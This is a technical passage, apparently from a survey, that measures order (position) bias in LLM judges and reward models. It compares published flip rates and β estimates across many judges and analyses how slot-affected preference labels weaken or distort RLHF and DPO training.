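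To find opposite biases, researchers need to look at each rater separately. They can show each person some pairs in both orders, far enough apart that the person is unlikely to remember them, and count the flips. If the two judgments of each pair are independent, a rater with a β of 1 would choose the first slot in about 88% of flips, and a rater with a β of −1 would choose the second slot just as often. Pooling their flips would again give an even split.

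## Order effects in LLM judges: size, direction and dependence on the quality gap

An LLM judge can compare the same pair twice with no memory of its first verdict, so researchers can measure its order effects more directly than a person's. They use several measures, and a judge can look heavily biased on one and unbiased on another.

### What each measure counts

Suppose a judge sees every pair in both orders and must always pick a winner. Let f₁ be the share of pairs in which it picks the first slot both times, and f₂ the share in which it picks the second slot both times. Then

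flip rate = f₁ + f₂

swap consistency = 1 − (f₁ + f₂)

share of first-slot choices = 1/2 + (f₁ − f₂)/2.

The last formula holds because a judge that picks the same response in both orders chooses each slot once, while a judge that flips chooses the same slot twice. f₁ − f₂ is also the average win rate of responses in the first slot minus their average win rate in the second. It equals D when the responses are equally good, but is usually smaller in real data because many pairs have a clear winner.

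The flip rate adds f₁ and f₂, the first-slot share depends on their difference, and β depends on their ratio (for independent judgments, f₁/f₂ = e^(2β), as shown earlier). Two invented judges show how far these can diverge:

| | First slot twice | Second slot twice | Flip rate | First-slot share | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge P | 20% | 20% | 40% | 50% | 0 |
| Judge Q | 11% | 1% | 12% | 55% | 1.2 |

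Judge P flips more than three times as often as judge Q, but its flips favor neither slot overall, whereas nearly all of judge Q's rare flips favor the same slot.

The quality gap also affects the flip rate, often more than β does. The next table assumes independent judgments:

| Quality gap | Flip rate, β = 0 | Flip rate, β = 1 | First-slot share, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 61% | 73% |
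| 1 | 39% | 50% | 69% |
| 2 | 21% | 29% | 61% |
| 4 | 4% | 5% | 52% |

A judge with no order effect flips more often on close pairs than a judge with β = 1 does on pairs with a quality gap of 2. Flip rates from different datasets are therefore hard to compare unless the datasets have similar quality gaps.

### Fifteen judges on two benchmarks

The largest early study is *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which shares its main title with Soumik's paper. It covers more than 150,000 evaluations by 15 judges. On MT-Bench, the judges compared 30 chatbots with a fixed baseline, Vicuna-13B, and had to pick a winner. On DevBench, a set of software development tasks, they compared ten models with a human baseline and could declare a tie.

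The study uses three metrics:

- Repetition stability is the average share of repeated, identical queries that give the most common verdict.
- Position consistency is the share of pairs with the same outcome in both orders.
- Preference fairness runs from −1, for a judge that always picks the first slot, to 1, for one that always picks the second.

The published formula for preference fairness multiplies the number of flips towards each slot by that slot's share of all flips, subtracts one product from the other and rescales the result. This simplifies to f₂ − f₁, the slot difference with its sign reversed. The table therefore gives the slot difference in percentage points, where positive numbers mean a bias towards the first slot. On DevBench, a win in one order and a tie in the other also counts towards the winning slot.

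| Judge | MT-Bench: outcome changed | MT-Bench: slot difference | DevBench: outcome changed | DevBench: slot difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 18% | −2 | 17% | +13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18% | −1 | 24% | −22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20% | +5 | 11% | +3 |
| GPT-4o | 24% | +12 | 20% | +12 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 41% | −32 | 29% | −23 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 43% | −18 | 77% | −75 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost no net preference for either slot on MT-Bench but a clear preference for the second slot on DevBench. A judge's order effect on one task is therefore a poor predictor of its order effect on another.

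### Measurements from 2026

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers on MT-Bench comparisons presented in both orders. It measured how far the share of choices that went to the first slot was from one half. The deviation ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. These are absolute values, so they don't show which slot a judge favoured.

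Small differences between these deviations may not mean much. By the formula above, Llama 3.3 70B's deviation of 0.057 would require a flip rate of at least 11.4%, but Norman and colleagues report 7.7%. Ties could explain the mismatch, because a judge that declares ties can pick the first slot less than half the time without favouring the second. The two figures also come from separate test protocols.

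Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts when the researchers repeated its evaluations, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992, but it had the largest deviation of all 21 judges. Repeating a prompt in the same order cannot detect an order effect, since a judge that always chose the first slot would have perfect test–retest reliability.

Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, report flips towards each slot separately. Twelve judges compared 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages on five criteria, and they could call ties. On average, a judge picked the first slot in both orders in 15.0% of decisions and the second slot in both orders in 4.2%. The flip ratio converts these figures into the units used here:

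β = ½ log(15.0/4.2) = 0.64

D = tanh(0.32) = 0.31

1 − D² = 0.91.

For a judge with this β, pooling votes from balanced orders would leave about 91% of its sensitivity near equal quality. But the averages combine judges with very different habits, and the calculation also assumes independent judgments. The same conversion for individual judges gives:

| Judge | First slot twice | Second slot twice | Verdict unchanged | β from flips |
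|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.7% | 3.5% | 31.1% | 1.28 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 14.5% | 1.5% | 70.9% | 1.13 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.1% | 6.7% | 67.0% | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2% | 1.1% | 86.8% | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.9% | 4.0% | 78.0% | −0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.2% | 3.3% | 87.4% | −0.20 |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 6.1% | 83.2% | −0.90 |

GPT-5 resembles judge Q. It picked the same slot in both orders in only 7% of decisions, but in those cases it favoured the second slot by six to one. Its order effect would matter little for most pairs but considerably for close ones.

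In the remaining decisions, the judge called a tie in only one of the two orders. Qwen3-32B had almost no net preference for either slot, choosing the first slot in both orders in 4.9% of decisions and the second in 5.7%. It still gave the same verdict in both orders only 68.1% of the time, mainly because of these one-order ties.

*BayesJudge* fits an order effect for three judges on pairs of news summaries from SummEval, a dataset with human ratings. Its published values are −0.11, −0.57 and −2.35. The model adds its parameter to one response's score and subtracts it from the other's, so the log-odds change by twice the published value. The values must therefore be doubled to match β as defined here:

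| Judge | Published value | β | First slot twice | Second slot twice | β from flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.11 | −0.22 | 38 pairs | 68 pairs | −0.29 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.57 | −1.14 | 27 pairs | 273 pairs | −1.16 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −2.35 | −4.70 | 1 pair | 794 pairs | −3.34 |

The last column, calculated from the paper's flip counts, supports the doubling. The two estimates for Claude Haiku 4.5 differ because only one flip went towards the first slot, which is too few to estimate the ratio precisely. By either estimate, the judge almost always picked the second of two similar summaries. With a β of −4.70, averaged votes would keep only about 4% of the judge's sensitivity near equal quality.

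A study that shows each pair once can still measure the first-slot share if it randomises the order. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the second response in 61.2% of 27,734 pairs, GPT-5.1 in 53.1% and Gemini 3 Flash in 52.1%. Claude's slot difference is −22 points. A constant order effect β changes choices most when the responses are equally good, so a difference this large requires a β of at least 0.46 in size. The true value is probably larger, since some pairs would have had a clear winner.

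### Does the effect fade as the quality gap grows?

A constant β changes fewer verdicts when one response is much better. As expected, Shi and colleagues found that their judges were most consistent when a chatbot was much stronger or weaker than the baseline, and least consistent when the two were evenly matched. Net preferences for a slot also tended to shrink as the gap grew. The GPT judges' net preferences stayed close to zero throughout, as the model predicts for a judge with a small β.

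This result is partly arithmetic, because the researchers calculated the quality gap and the consistency from the same verdicts. Let w be the share of questions that a chatbot wins in both orders and l the share that it loses in both. The researchers counted every other result as half a win and defined the gap as the distance of the overall win rate from one half, which equals |w − l|/2. Consistency is at least w + l, so it is at least twice the gap. For example, a chatbot with a win rate of 90% must have a consistency of at least 80%.

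A judge could be consistent even when two chatbots are evenly matched, by reliably preferring one on half the questions and the other on the rest. The low consistency at small gaps is therefore real evidence, but a better test would estimate the gap from separate data, such as human votes.

Benchmarks of different difficulty provide another test. Norman and colleagues compared flip rates on MT-Bench with those on JudgeBench, whose items have objectively correct answers. The median flip rate across 16 judges was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. The rate rose from 8% to 25% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 13% to 38% for GPT-4o-mini, and both agreed with about two-thirds of JudgeBench's labels. It fell by about 40% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which agreed with about 96% of the labels.

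This fits the model if a judge's flips depend on the quality gap it perceives. One judge may easily detect a wrong answer that another rates as highly as the right one. But the benchmarks also differ in other ways, and a judge that cannot tell two answers apart would flip more often even with no order effect.

The 2023 experiment that compared Vicuna with ChatGPT and with the weaker Alpaca can be used to test whether β is constant. ChatGPT was the judge. Converting Vicuna's win rates into log-odds, and counting every question it did not win as a loss, gives a β of about −2.6 against ChatGPT and −1.4 against Alpaca. The difference is probably too large to be due to chance, even with only 80 questions per opponent. If the quality gap varies from question to question, both estimates are closer to zero than they should be, possibly by different amounts. A constant β predicts that order will change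 fewer verdicts as the gap grows, but it may not predict accurately how many.

### The favoured slot changes with the prompt

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* tested whether it matters if the prompt puts a news article before or after the two summaries being compared. Four judges compared pairs of summaries of the same article, and every summary had a target length of 10% of the article's.

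| Judge | Article first: flip rate | Article first: slot difference | Article last: flip rate | Article last: slot difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 53% | +51 | 33% | −18 |
| GPT-5-mini | 27% | +4 | 49% | −32 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 25% | +13 | 24% | −1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28% | −7 | 46% | −26 |

Three of the four judges favoured the first slot when the article came first and the second slot when it came last, although the preference was very small in two of these cases. In seven of the eight rows of results, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed most. By the same reasoning as for Claude Sonnet 4.5, its β must be at least 1.1 with the article first and at most −0.4 with the article last. Correcting votes from one layout with an order effect estimated from the other would make the scores worse.

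Allowing a judge to answer "Equal" can change its order effect, even if it rarely gives that answer. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered "Equal" in almost none of the comparisons, but with the article first, adding the option raised its first-slot share from 76% to 84%. With the article last, GPT-4o-mini's first-slot share rose from 37% to 60% of the verdicts that named a winner, so it went from favouring the second slot to favouring the first.

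The data for GPT-4o-mini show how much one model can vary across studies. The β values come from the flip ratio and are only approximate:

| Task | First slot twice | Second slot twice | β from flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot responses in seven languages | 22.1% | 6.7% | 0.60 |
| News summaries, article first | 10.7% | 17.3% | −0.24 |
| News summaries, article last | 10.2% | 35.8% | −0.63 |
| SummEval summaries | 27 pairs | 273 pairs | −1.16 |

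Claude Haiku 4.5 varies even more. Its first-slot share on MT-Bench was within about four percentage points of 50%, but on SummEval it picked the second summary almost every time the order changed its verdict. The cause is unclear because these studies differ in task, prompt and treatment of ties.

Order effects also vary by criterion. Mikhailov and colleagues scored each verdict as +1 for the first slot, −1 for the second and 0 for a tie. The average was 0.20 for relevance but only 0.06 for naturalness. It was about 0.2 in Spanish, English and Norwegian but below 0.1 in French, Hindi and Yoruba. The researchers caution that the language subsets contain different tasks and responses, so language itself may not explain the difference.

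In the summary study, the researchers also had judges write an analysis of each summary before comparing the pair on four criteria, with "Equal" allowed. The verdict changed with the order in a median of 43% of pairs for informativeness and 4% for fluency. The fluency figure is low partly because the judges often answered "Equal" in both orders. Across all criteria, combining the analysis with an "Equal" option reduced order disagreement by 44–65%, but the judges consistently chose a winner in only 9–29% of cases, so a protocol can look much less biased because it produces fewer decisions.

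### Order effects that cancel out

A judge with no net preference for either slot may still depend on order, favouring the first slot in some pairs and the second in others. Repeated prompts can reveal this, because if β were zero for every pair, swapping the responses would change the winner no more often than repeating the prompt in the same order.

When the article came last in the prompt, GPT-OSS-120b picked the first slot in both orders in 11.3% of pairs and the second slot in both orders in 12.3%, which gives a β of only −0.04. Swapping the summaries changed the winner in 23.7% of all pairs. When the researchers repeated identical prompts on a quarter of the articles, 14.9% of the model's verdicts changed.

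As shown earlier, a pair's flip rate exceeds the disagreement between repeats by the square of the difference between a response's win rates in the two orders. The excess here averages about 9 percentage points (0.09), and the square root of 0.09 is 0.30. Order therefore typically changed a summary's chance of winning by about 30 percentage points, but these changes almost cancelled out across pairs.

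Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a repetition stability of 0.96 on MT-Bench. With three repeats and two options, this means that two identical queries disagreed about 8% of the time. Swapping the responses changed the winner in 18% of pairs, but the slot difference was only one point. The 8% and 18% figures are only roughly comparable because Shi and colleagues measured stability on a small sample of the questions.

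Given these results, correcting votes with a single β per judge would change almost nothing, because the fitted value would be close to zero. Pooling the two orders would still shrink the estimated quality gaps. If order changes a response's chance of winning by 30 percentage points in close contests, the loss of sensitivity is about 9% (0.30²). This modest loss would not show up in either the first-slot share or the fitted β.

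### Is there a Type B pattern?

A judge with a Type B effect would be more sensitive to response quality in one slot than in the other. It would then favour one slot when both responses were good and the other when both were bad, which could also produce biases that cancel on average. None of the measurements above compares good pairs with bad pairs, so they neither establish nor rule out a Type B effect.

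Comparisons with a fixed baseline could provide a partial test. Set the baseline's score to zero, and let w₁ and w₂ be the judge's sensitivities to the first and second slots. Moving a chatbot with score s from the second slot to the first then changes its log-odds of winning by

(w₁ − w₂)s + 2β.

This change is the same for every chatbot if the sensitivities are equal; otherwise it increases or decreases steadily from the weakest chatbot to the strongest, and can change sign. Shi and colleagues have suitable data, with 30 chatbots compared against one baseline, but their main analysis uses the absolute size of the quality gap, which groups chatbots that are better than the baseline with those that are worse.

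Confirming a positive result would still require a second baseline of different quality. With only one baseline, a chatbot's score determines both the quality gap and the average quality of the pair, so a skewed link could produce a similar trend.

### What the measurements suggest about causes

The layout experiment is the strongest evidence about causes because the researchers changed only where the article appeared. A fixed preference for the summary read first, or last, would favour the same slot in both layouts. Three judges switched slots, which counts against a fixed preference as the complete explanation. Being next to the article seems to matter, although GPT-4o-mini favoured the second summary in both layouts. The experiment doesn't show what happens inside the model.

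The same researchers suggest that judges rely on position when they cannot tell which summary is better. The JudgeBench results fit this explanation. However, textual similarity does not predict flips. Flipped pairs had an average similarity of 0.876 and consistent pairs 0.868, where 1 means that two texts have the same representation. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because texts with similar wording can differ in quality.

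Shi and colleagues found only a very weak relationship between position bias and the length of the question, the responses or the whole prompt. The effect of labels is harder to rule out, because in several of these studies the first response is always A and the second always B. A preference for the letter A would therefore look like a preference for the first position.

### Stronger and reasoning models

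Small, older models often have the largest order effects. In PRIMEAPE, Qwen2.5-7B kept 31% of its verdicts after the order was swapped, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each kept 87%. In the study by Norman and colleagues, the median deviation was 0.029 for the ten judges grouped as frontier and open-source systems and 0.050 for the other eleven.

Among capable models, newer or larger ones are not reliably less biased. GPT-5.4 had a deviation of 0.083, higher than GPT-4o's 0.045 and much higher than the smaller GPT-5.4-mini's 0.013. Claude Sonnet 4 had almost no net preference in either PRIMEAPE or the MT-Bench test, but its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, chose the second response 61% of the time on another dataset. The Claude results could differ because of the model, the prompt or the type of question.

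The evidence on whether reasoning reduces order effects is also mixed. On MT-Bench, the reasoning model o1-mini was as consistent as GPT-4o, at 76%. In the summary study, GPT-OSS-120b, which reasoned before answering, had the lowest flip rate in both layouts. GPT-5-mini, which the researchers set to minimal reasoning, flipped on 49% of pairs with the article last. But these two models also differ in other ways, so reasoning may not explain the gap. Norman and colleagues switched off built-in reasoning where they could, including for GPT-5.4, so their results may not apply to those models in normal use.

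Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, left three judges at their default reasoning settings and tested them on 500 pairs from Chatbot Arena. They also tried warning the judge about position bias in advance, and asking it to criticise its first verdict and then reconsider. The table shows how often the verdict stayed the same after a swap:

| Judge | Standard prompt | Warning | Self-criticism |
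|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.4% | 85.6% | 91.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 83.7% | 86.4% | 87.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.0% | 83.9% | 78.2% |

Even with default reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 changed about one verdict in eight. Its deviation on MT-Bench was only 0.004, so its flips may largely cancel out, as judge P's do. Neither technique helped all three judges, and most changes were only a few points. Yin and colleagues did not separate flips caused by order from random variation, which reasoning can increase. In the summary study, GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-120b changed 13–15% of their verdicts when given identical prompts, while the two judges that did not reason changed only 2–4%.

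A direct test would run each model on the same pairs with reasoning on and off, showing each pair in both orders and repeating each comparison. It should include current models, because GPT-5.4, one of the newest judges in these studies, dates from March 2026.

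## Reward models trained on order-affected comparisons

The usual training loss for a reward model comes straight from the Bradley–Terry model, as Lambert shows in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026):

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected),

where r_chosen is the score of the response that the rater picked and r_rejected is the score of the other one. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69, and the loss falls towards zero as the chosen response pulls ahead. Lambert's sample code takes the two responses already sorted into chosen and rejected. It has no input for the slot in which each one appeared.

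### What the chosen–rejected format erases

In an earlier example, response A won 80 of 100 comparisons from the first slot and 60 of 100 from the second. In the chosen–rejected format, these votes become 140 rows with A chosen and 60 rows with B chosen. A rater with no order effect who prefers A 70% of the time could produce the same file.

A developer who has kept the slots can add β to the loss. Writing m for r_chosen − r_rejected, the loss becomes

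- chosen response was first: −log σ(m + β)
- chosen response was second: −log σ(m − β).

Training then adjusts β along with the reward model's other parameters. If the data doesn't record the slots, the developer cannot tell whether σ(m + β) or σ(m − β) applies to a given row. If the order was random, each row's probability is the average of the two. That average is the same for β and −β, so the developer cannot recover the direction of the bias. The size of β slightly changes the averaged curve's shape, making it not quite logistic, but a rater whose errors follow Thurstone's normal curve would produce a similar deviation.

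*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) uses a safer format that records response 1, response 2, and whether response 1 won. This preserves the order as long as response 1 is the one the rater saw first.

If the order is random, one can estimate β from the overall excess of wins in one slot, even when each pair appears only once. But if the first response always comes from one source, and its text reveals that source, the reward model cannot separate β from quality. The earlier test that always put new chatbots' answers before old ones' had the same problem.

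### Random order: a weaker push towards better responses

A policy is the set of probabilities with which a language model gives each possible response. Developers usually train the policy to earn high rewards while penalising it for moving away from a reference policy, the model as it was before this stage. The penalty is a constant τ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the two sets of probabilities differ. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the ideal solution, which in this notation is

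policy(y) ∝ reference(y) × exp(r(y)/τ).

Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equally often, one is better by 1, and τ is 0.5. The trained policy then gives the better response 88% of the time (odds of e² to 1). If the rater has a D of 0.8 and the order is random, the reward model learns a gap of 0.39 instead of 1, and the trained policy gives the better response 69% of the time.

Multiplying every reward by 0.39 has the same effect as dividing τ by 0.39. The developer could therefore restore the 88% by lowering τ to about 0.2. They might do this without knowing about the order effect, because the first run changed the model too little. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, limits the KL divergence instead of choosing τ directly. Under a fixed limit, rescaling all the rewards does not change the resulting model.

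A single τ cannot repair shrinkage that varies. Small gaps shrink proportionally more than large ones, so the scale that restores a gap of 1 in this example turns a gap of 4 into 6.6. Shrinkage also differs between judges. Suppose a developer gives each type of prompt to a different LLM judge, and the judges have the order effects estimated earlier from the *BayesJudge* results. With the same true gap of 1 and the same τ of 0.5, training would give:

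| Judge for this type of prompt | β | Reward gap learned | Better response's share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No order effect | 0 | 1.00 | 88% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.22 | 0.99 | 88% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.14 | 0.75 | 82% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −4.70 | 0.04 | 52% |

The calculation assumes that the judges are equally sensitive to quality and that order effects measured on news summaries carry over to other tasks. If so, the policy would learn almost nothing on the prompts that Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled. Lowering τ to 0.02 would bring those prompts up to 88%. But on the prompts that DeepSeek labelled, the policy would then almost always give the highest-reward response, even where the reward model had scored it wrongly. A single judge whose order effect varies by task would cause the same problem.

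When raters disagree, an order effect reduces the affected rater's influence, and training can also magnify that loss. Suppose one rater prefers a concise response by 1, another prefers a detailed response by 1, and only the second has an order effect, with a D of 0.8. Their pooled votes put the concise response ahead by 0.27. With τ at 0.1, the trained policy gives the concise response 94% of the time, although the two raters' preferences are equally strong.

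### Order tied to source: a reward for the source's style

If a developer always shows a new model's responses first and an old model's second, the symmetric fit adds β to the lead of every response from the new model. A reward model doesn't receive the name of the source, but it can learn features that reveal it, such as a typical opening phrase or frequent bullet points. It then rewards those features in any response.

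Suppose β is 0.5, and 20% of the reference policy's responses have the new model's style but are no better than the rest. The false bonus multiplies the odds of that style by exp(0.5/τ). That style's share of responses rises to 40% when τ is 0.5 and to 97% when τ is 0.1.

Shapira and colleagues prove that training makes a trait more common exactly when responses with the trait have a higher average value of exp(r/τ) under the reference policy than responses without it. They study sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's false belief, but the theorem covers any trait. The change also depends on how common the trait already is. If the reference policy never writes in the new model's style, the bonus cannot make that style more common.

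They find a similar result for best-of-N sampling, in which a system generates N responses and returns the one with the highest reward. In the example, if the bonus outweighed every difference in quality, best-of-8 sampling would raise the style's share from 20% to 83%.

Shapira and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward, just large enough to stop the trait from becoming more common. The same penalty could stop a source's style from spreading. But if the new model's responses really are better, the penalty would also block some of that improvement.

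### Order bias in AI-generated labels

He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, measured order bias in the kind of labels developers use for training. They asked open-weight LLM judges to compare pairs of responses that people had already compared, using 1,000 test examples from three datasets. Each judge saw the pairs once with the human-preferred response first and once with it second. On average, the judges agreed with the human choice 63.03% of the time when it came first and 69.30% when it came second.

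Averaging their published results by dataset shows that the overall figures combine opposite changes:

| Dataset | Agreement, human choice first | Agreement, human choice second |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 56.9% | 76.2% |
| Helpfulness | 65.7% | 70.0% |
| Harmlessness | 67.5% | 59.0% |

The harmlessness prompt asked which response was more harmful, so a judge that tends to name the second response will agree with people more often when the harmless response comes first. The judges had this tendency in all three datasets. Reversing the harmlessness results to account for the prompt's wording raises the average difference between the slots from 6.3 to 10.9 percentage points.

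A Llama model with 70 billion parameters showed the largest difference. On the Reddit summaries, it agreed with people 27.5% of the time when the summary they preferred came first and 93.8% when that summary came second. If every pair had the same quality gap, β would be about −1.8.

He and colleagues suggest that judges struggle with long prompts and favour the second response because it is closer to the final instruction. This resembles the finding that judges of news summaries often favoured the summary next to the article. He and colleagues also had judges rate each response separately from 1 to 10, so neither response came first. For all ten judges tested, these ratings agreed with people more often than the pairwise verdicts did. Removing the order may explain part of that advantage, but the questions also differed. For example, the pairwise harmlessness prompt asked for the more harmful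 response and then ended with "Preferred Response=", which could have confused a judge.

The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen2-7B, with labels from Qwen2-72B. Qwen2-72B had agreed with people on 58% of the Reddit summaries when the summary people preferred came first and 85% when it came second, for a β of about −0.7. One of the training methods was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The DPO-trained model still beat the reference model in 78% of comparisons.

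This fits the theory, because both responses in each training pair came from the model being trained, so the order effect could not consistently favour one source. With a β of −0.7, the judge also keeps 89% of its sensitivity to quality differences when the two responses are close in quality. But the researchers did not train another model on labels without an order effect, so the 78% does not show how much the bias harmed training. Training on the separate ratings gave win rates of 66% to 98%, depending on the algorithm, so the choice of algorithm could easily hide an order effect.

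### Reward models that read both responses

Some reward models take two responses as input and score one against the other. These models can have an order effect of their own, even when their training labels don't favour either position.

*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes one such case. The researchers trained an evaluator on human comparisons of chatbot replies, showing the replies in random order. They then tested it with the preferred reply always first. Let s(c, r) be its score when the chosen reply comes first and s(r, c) its score when the rejected reply does. The score splits into two parts:

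content part = [s(c, r) − s(r, c)] / 2

order part = [s(c, r) + s(r, c)] / 2.

On 8,552 test pairs, the order part was on average 1.5 times as large as the content part, and its mean was +1.26, in favour of the first reply. The fixed test order had therefore inflated the evaluator's accuracy.

The researchers checked for order effects by swapping the order within 100 pairs. The scores before and after the swap had a correlation of −0.94, which they took as a good sign. But a constant order effect β gives scores of x + β and −x + β, whose correlation is −1 however large β is. A valid check counts how often the content part, x, is positive.

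Other reward models also depend heavily on order. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), RRM-7B scored 75.8% on a test of instruction following, but only 29.6% when the researchers changed the order of the responses. Their own model was much more stable. They had randomised the order when collecting its rewards, but it also judged responses against written criteria, so randomising may not be the only reason for its stability.

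*A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) trains its reward model on each pair in both orders and adds a penalty for inconsistent verdicts. The reward is the chance that a new response beats a fixed comparison response. Any remaining order effect would weaken this reward, even if the new response always appeared in the favoured slot. With no order effect, improving a response from equal quality to a lead of 1 raises its chance of winning by 23 percentage points. With an order effect of β = 2, the same improvement adds only 7 points, because the response already wins 88% of the time at equal quality.

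In *Writing-Zero* (2025), a reward model for creative writing at first favoured the second response. During reinforcement learning, the share of comparisons in which it chose the first response moved towards 50%, but kept varying from batch to batch until the researchers weighted the training examples to account for position bias. An even split is encouraging, though it can hide opposite biases on different pairs.

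### A simulation that amounts to a test of order effects

No published experiment appears to have compared policies trained on labels with and without an order effect. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) studies a related effect, that of the order in which a judge reads its scoring criteria. Changing that order changed which response ranked first on 21–38% of items for GPT-OSS-120b, even though it had the smallest bias of the judges tested. The paper leaves the effect on model training for later work.

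*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* trains models on biased AI labels and improves the results by correcting those labels with a smaller set of human labels. It corrects for the judge's bias as a whole, so it does not isolate the effect of order.

A simulation by Kallus comes closest. It tests what happens when the true link is not logistic, using the curve

0.5σ(4(u − s)) + 0.5σ(4(u + s)),

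where u is the difference in reward and s controls the distance from the logistic curve. Multiplying out the brackets gives the average of σ(4u + 4s) and σ(4u − 4s). This is exactly the order-averaged curve of a rater with a sensitivity of 4 and an order effect of β = 4s. Kallus does not mention order effects, so this reading is an inference from the formula.

| s | β | Chance of picking the first of two equal responses | Sensitivity that remains near equal quality |
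|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 98% | 7% |
| 1.5 | 6 | 99.8% | 1% |

Kallus compared DPO, which assumes the logistic curve, with three methods that don't require the developer to specify the link:

- PSPO alternates between updating the policy and fitting the best curve that never falls as u increases.
- OSPO estimates the curve by smoothing the votes of comparisons with similar values of u.
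- RSPO tries to give pairs that the first-listed response won a higher u than pairs that it lost, so it needs no curve. In practice, it replaces this ranking goal with a smoother logistic loss.

All four methods derive u from the policy itself. A response's implied reward is higher the more training has raised its probability relative to the reference policy.

Kallus ran the simulation 1,000 times, each with ten possible responses and 1,000 comparisons. All four methods did well when s was zero. As s grew, DPO's policies earned less reward. RSPO held up when s was small but also declined as s grew, because of its logistic loss. PSPO did less well overall, but its performance barely changed with s. OSPO did best at every value of s.

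Every policy had the same KL limit, so uniform shrinkage would have done no harm. A larger s also makes the votes less informative, but this affects OSPO as much as DPO. DPO's extra loss must therefore come largely from the shape of the averaged curve, which the logistic link cannot match.

Kallus then trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on 5,000 prompts. A reward model supplied the true rewards, which were converted into simulated votes using the same family of curves. DPO again got worse as s grew. PSPO, OSPO and RSPO held up better, and RSPO was the most stable of the three. The experiment had only four runs, so it supports the general pattern but not precise comparisons.

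These methods would help most with strongly biased judges. The average flips in PRIMEAPE gave a β of 0.64, which corresponds to an s of only 0.16. At that level, the averaged curve is still close to a rescaled logistic curve.

### Methods that use only the winner, or fit the curve to win rates

*Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) avoids the link in a different way, without estimating how much better one output is than another. Its algorithm makes a small random change to the policy and asks a rater to compare the outputs of the old and changed versions several times. If the changed version wins most of the votes, the algorithm moves the policy in the direction of the change, and otherwise in the opposite direction.

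The method assumes a symmetric link, and the published algorithm always lists the changed policy's outputs first. If a developer showed the outputs to the rater in that order, a slot preference could decide the vote, since a small change makes little difference to quality. With a β of 0.3 and 101 independent votes, a changed policy of equal quality would win a majority about 93% of the time. The algorithm would then follow most of its random changes, good or bad, and collecting more votes would make this worse.

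Randomizing the order solves the problem because the averaged curve is symmetric and still gives the better policy a higher chance of winning, but it requires more votes. Part of Zhang and Ying's error bound depends on the slope of the link at zero. If D is 0.8, keeping that part unchanged takes 7.7 times as many votes.

Yamasaki (2026), in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, estimates both the scores and the link from ordinary win rates. The method first estimates the scores using the logistic curve as the link. It then replaces that curve with the best-fitting symmetric curve that never falls, re-estimates the scores, and continues alternating between the two steps. Too many rounds overfit the data, so Yamasaki uses cross-validation to decide when to stop.

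The method improved rankings in most tests on football, baseball and tennis results. It also improved predictions for football and baseball when there was little training data, and for tennis over a wider range of training data sizes. With little data, though, much of the gain may come from less overfitting rather than a better link.

The method combines all of a pair's matches into one win rate, so it discards the venue. In the football data, 20 teams played 380 matches, so each team hosted every other team once. Home advantage therefore affects the full dataset only through the averaged curve. The method can learn that curve, but it cannot estimate home advantage itself.

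### What a flexible curve cannot undo

A link fitted without slot data can describe the averaged curve only if every pair has the same balance of orders. In an earlier example with a β of 1, A won 63.9% of its comparisons with an equally good B because it appeared first 80% of the time. With the same rater, a response C that is better than D by 0.72 also wins 63.9% if that pair appears equally often in both orders. Any curve that turns a quality gap into a win rate must treat these two results alike, however flexible its shape, because distinguishing the pairs requires the missing slot data.

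The developer can do better by keeping each response's slot and always defining u as the first response's reward minus the second's. PSPO and OSPO do not require a symmetric link, so in principle they could then learn a slot advantage or a Gumbel-type skew directly. RSPO's practical version assumes a symmetric link, so it would not gain in the same way. Shuffling the responses balances the order only if it happens before the rater sees them, since later shuffling just hides the order the rater saw.

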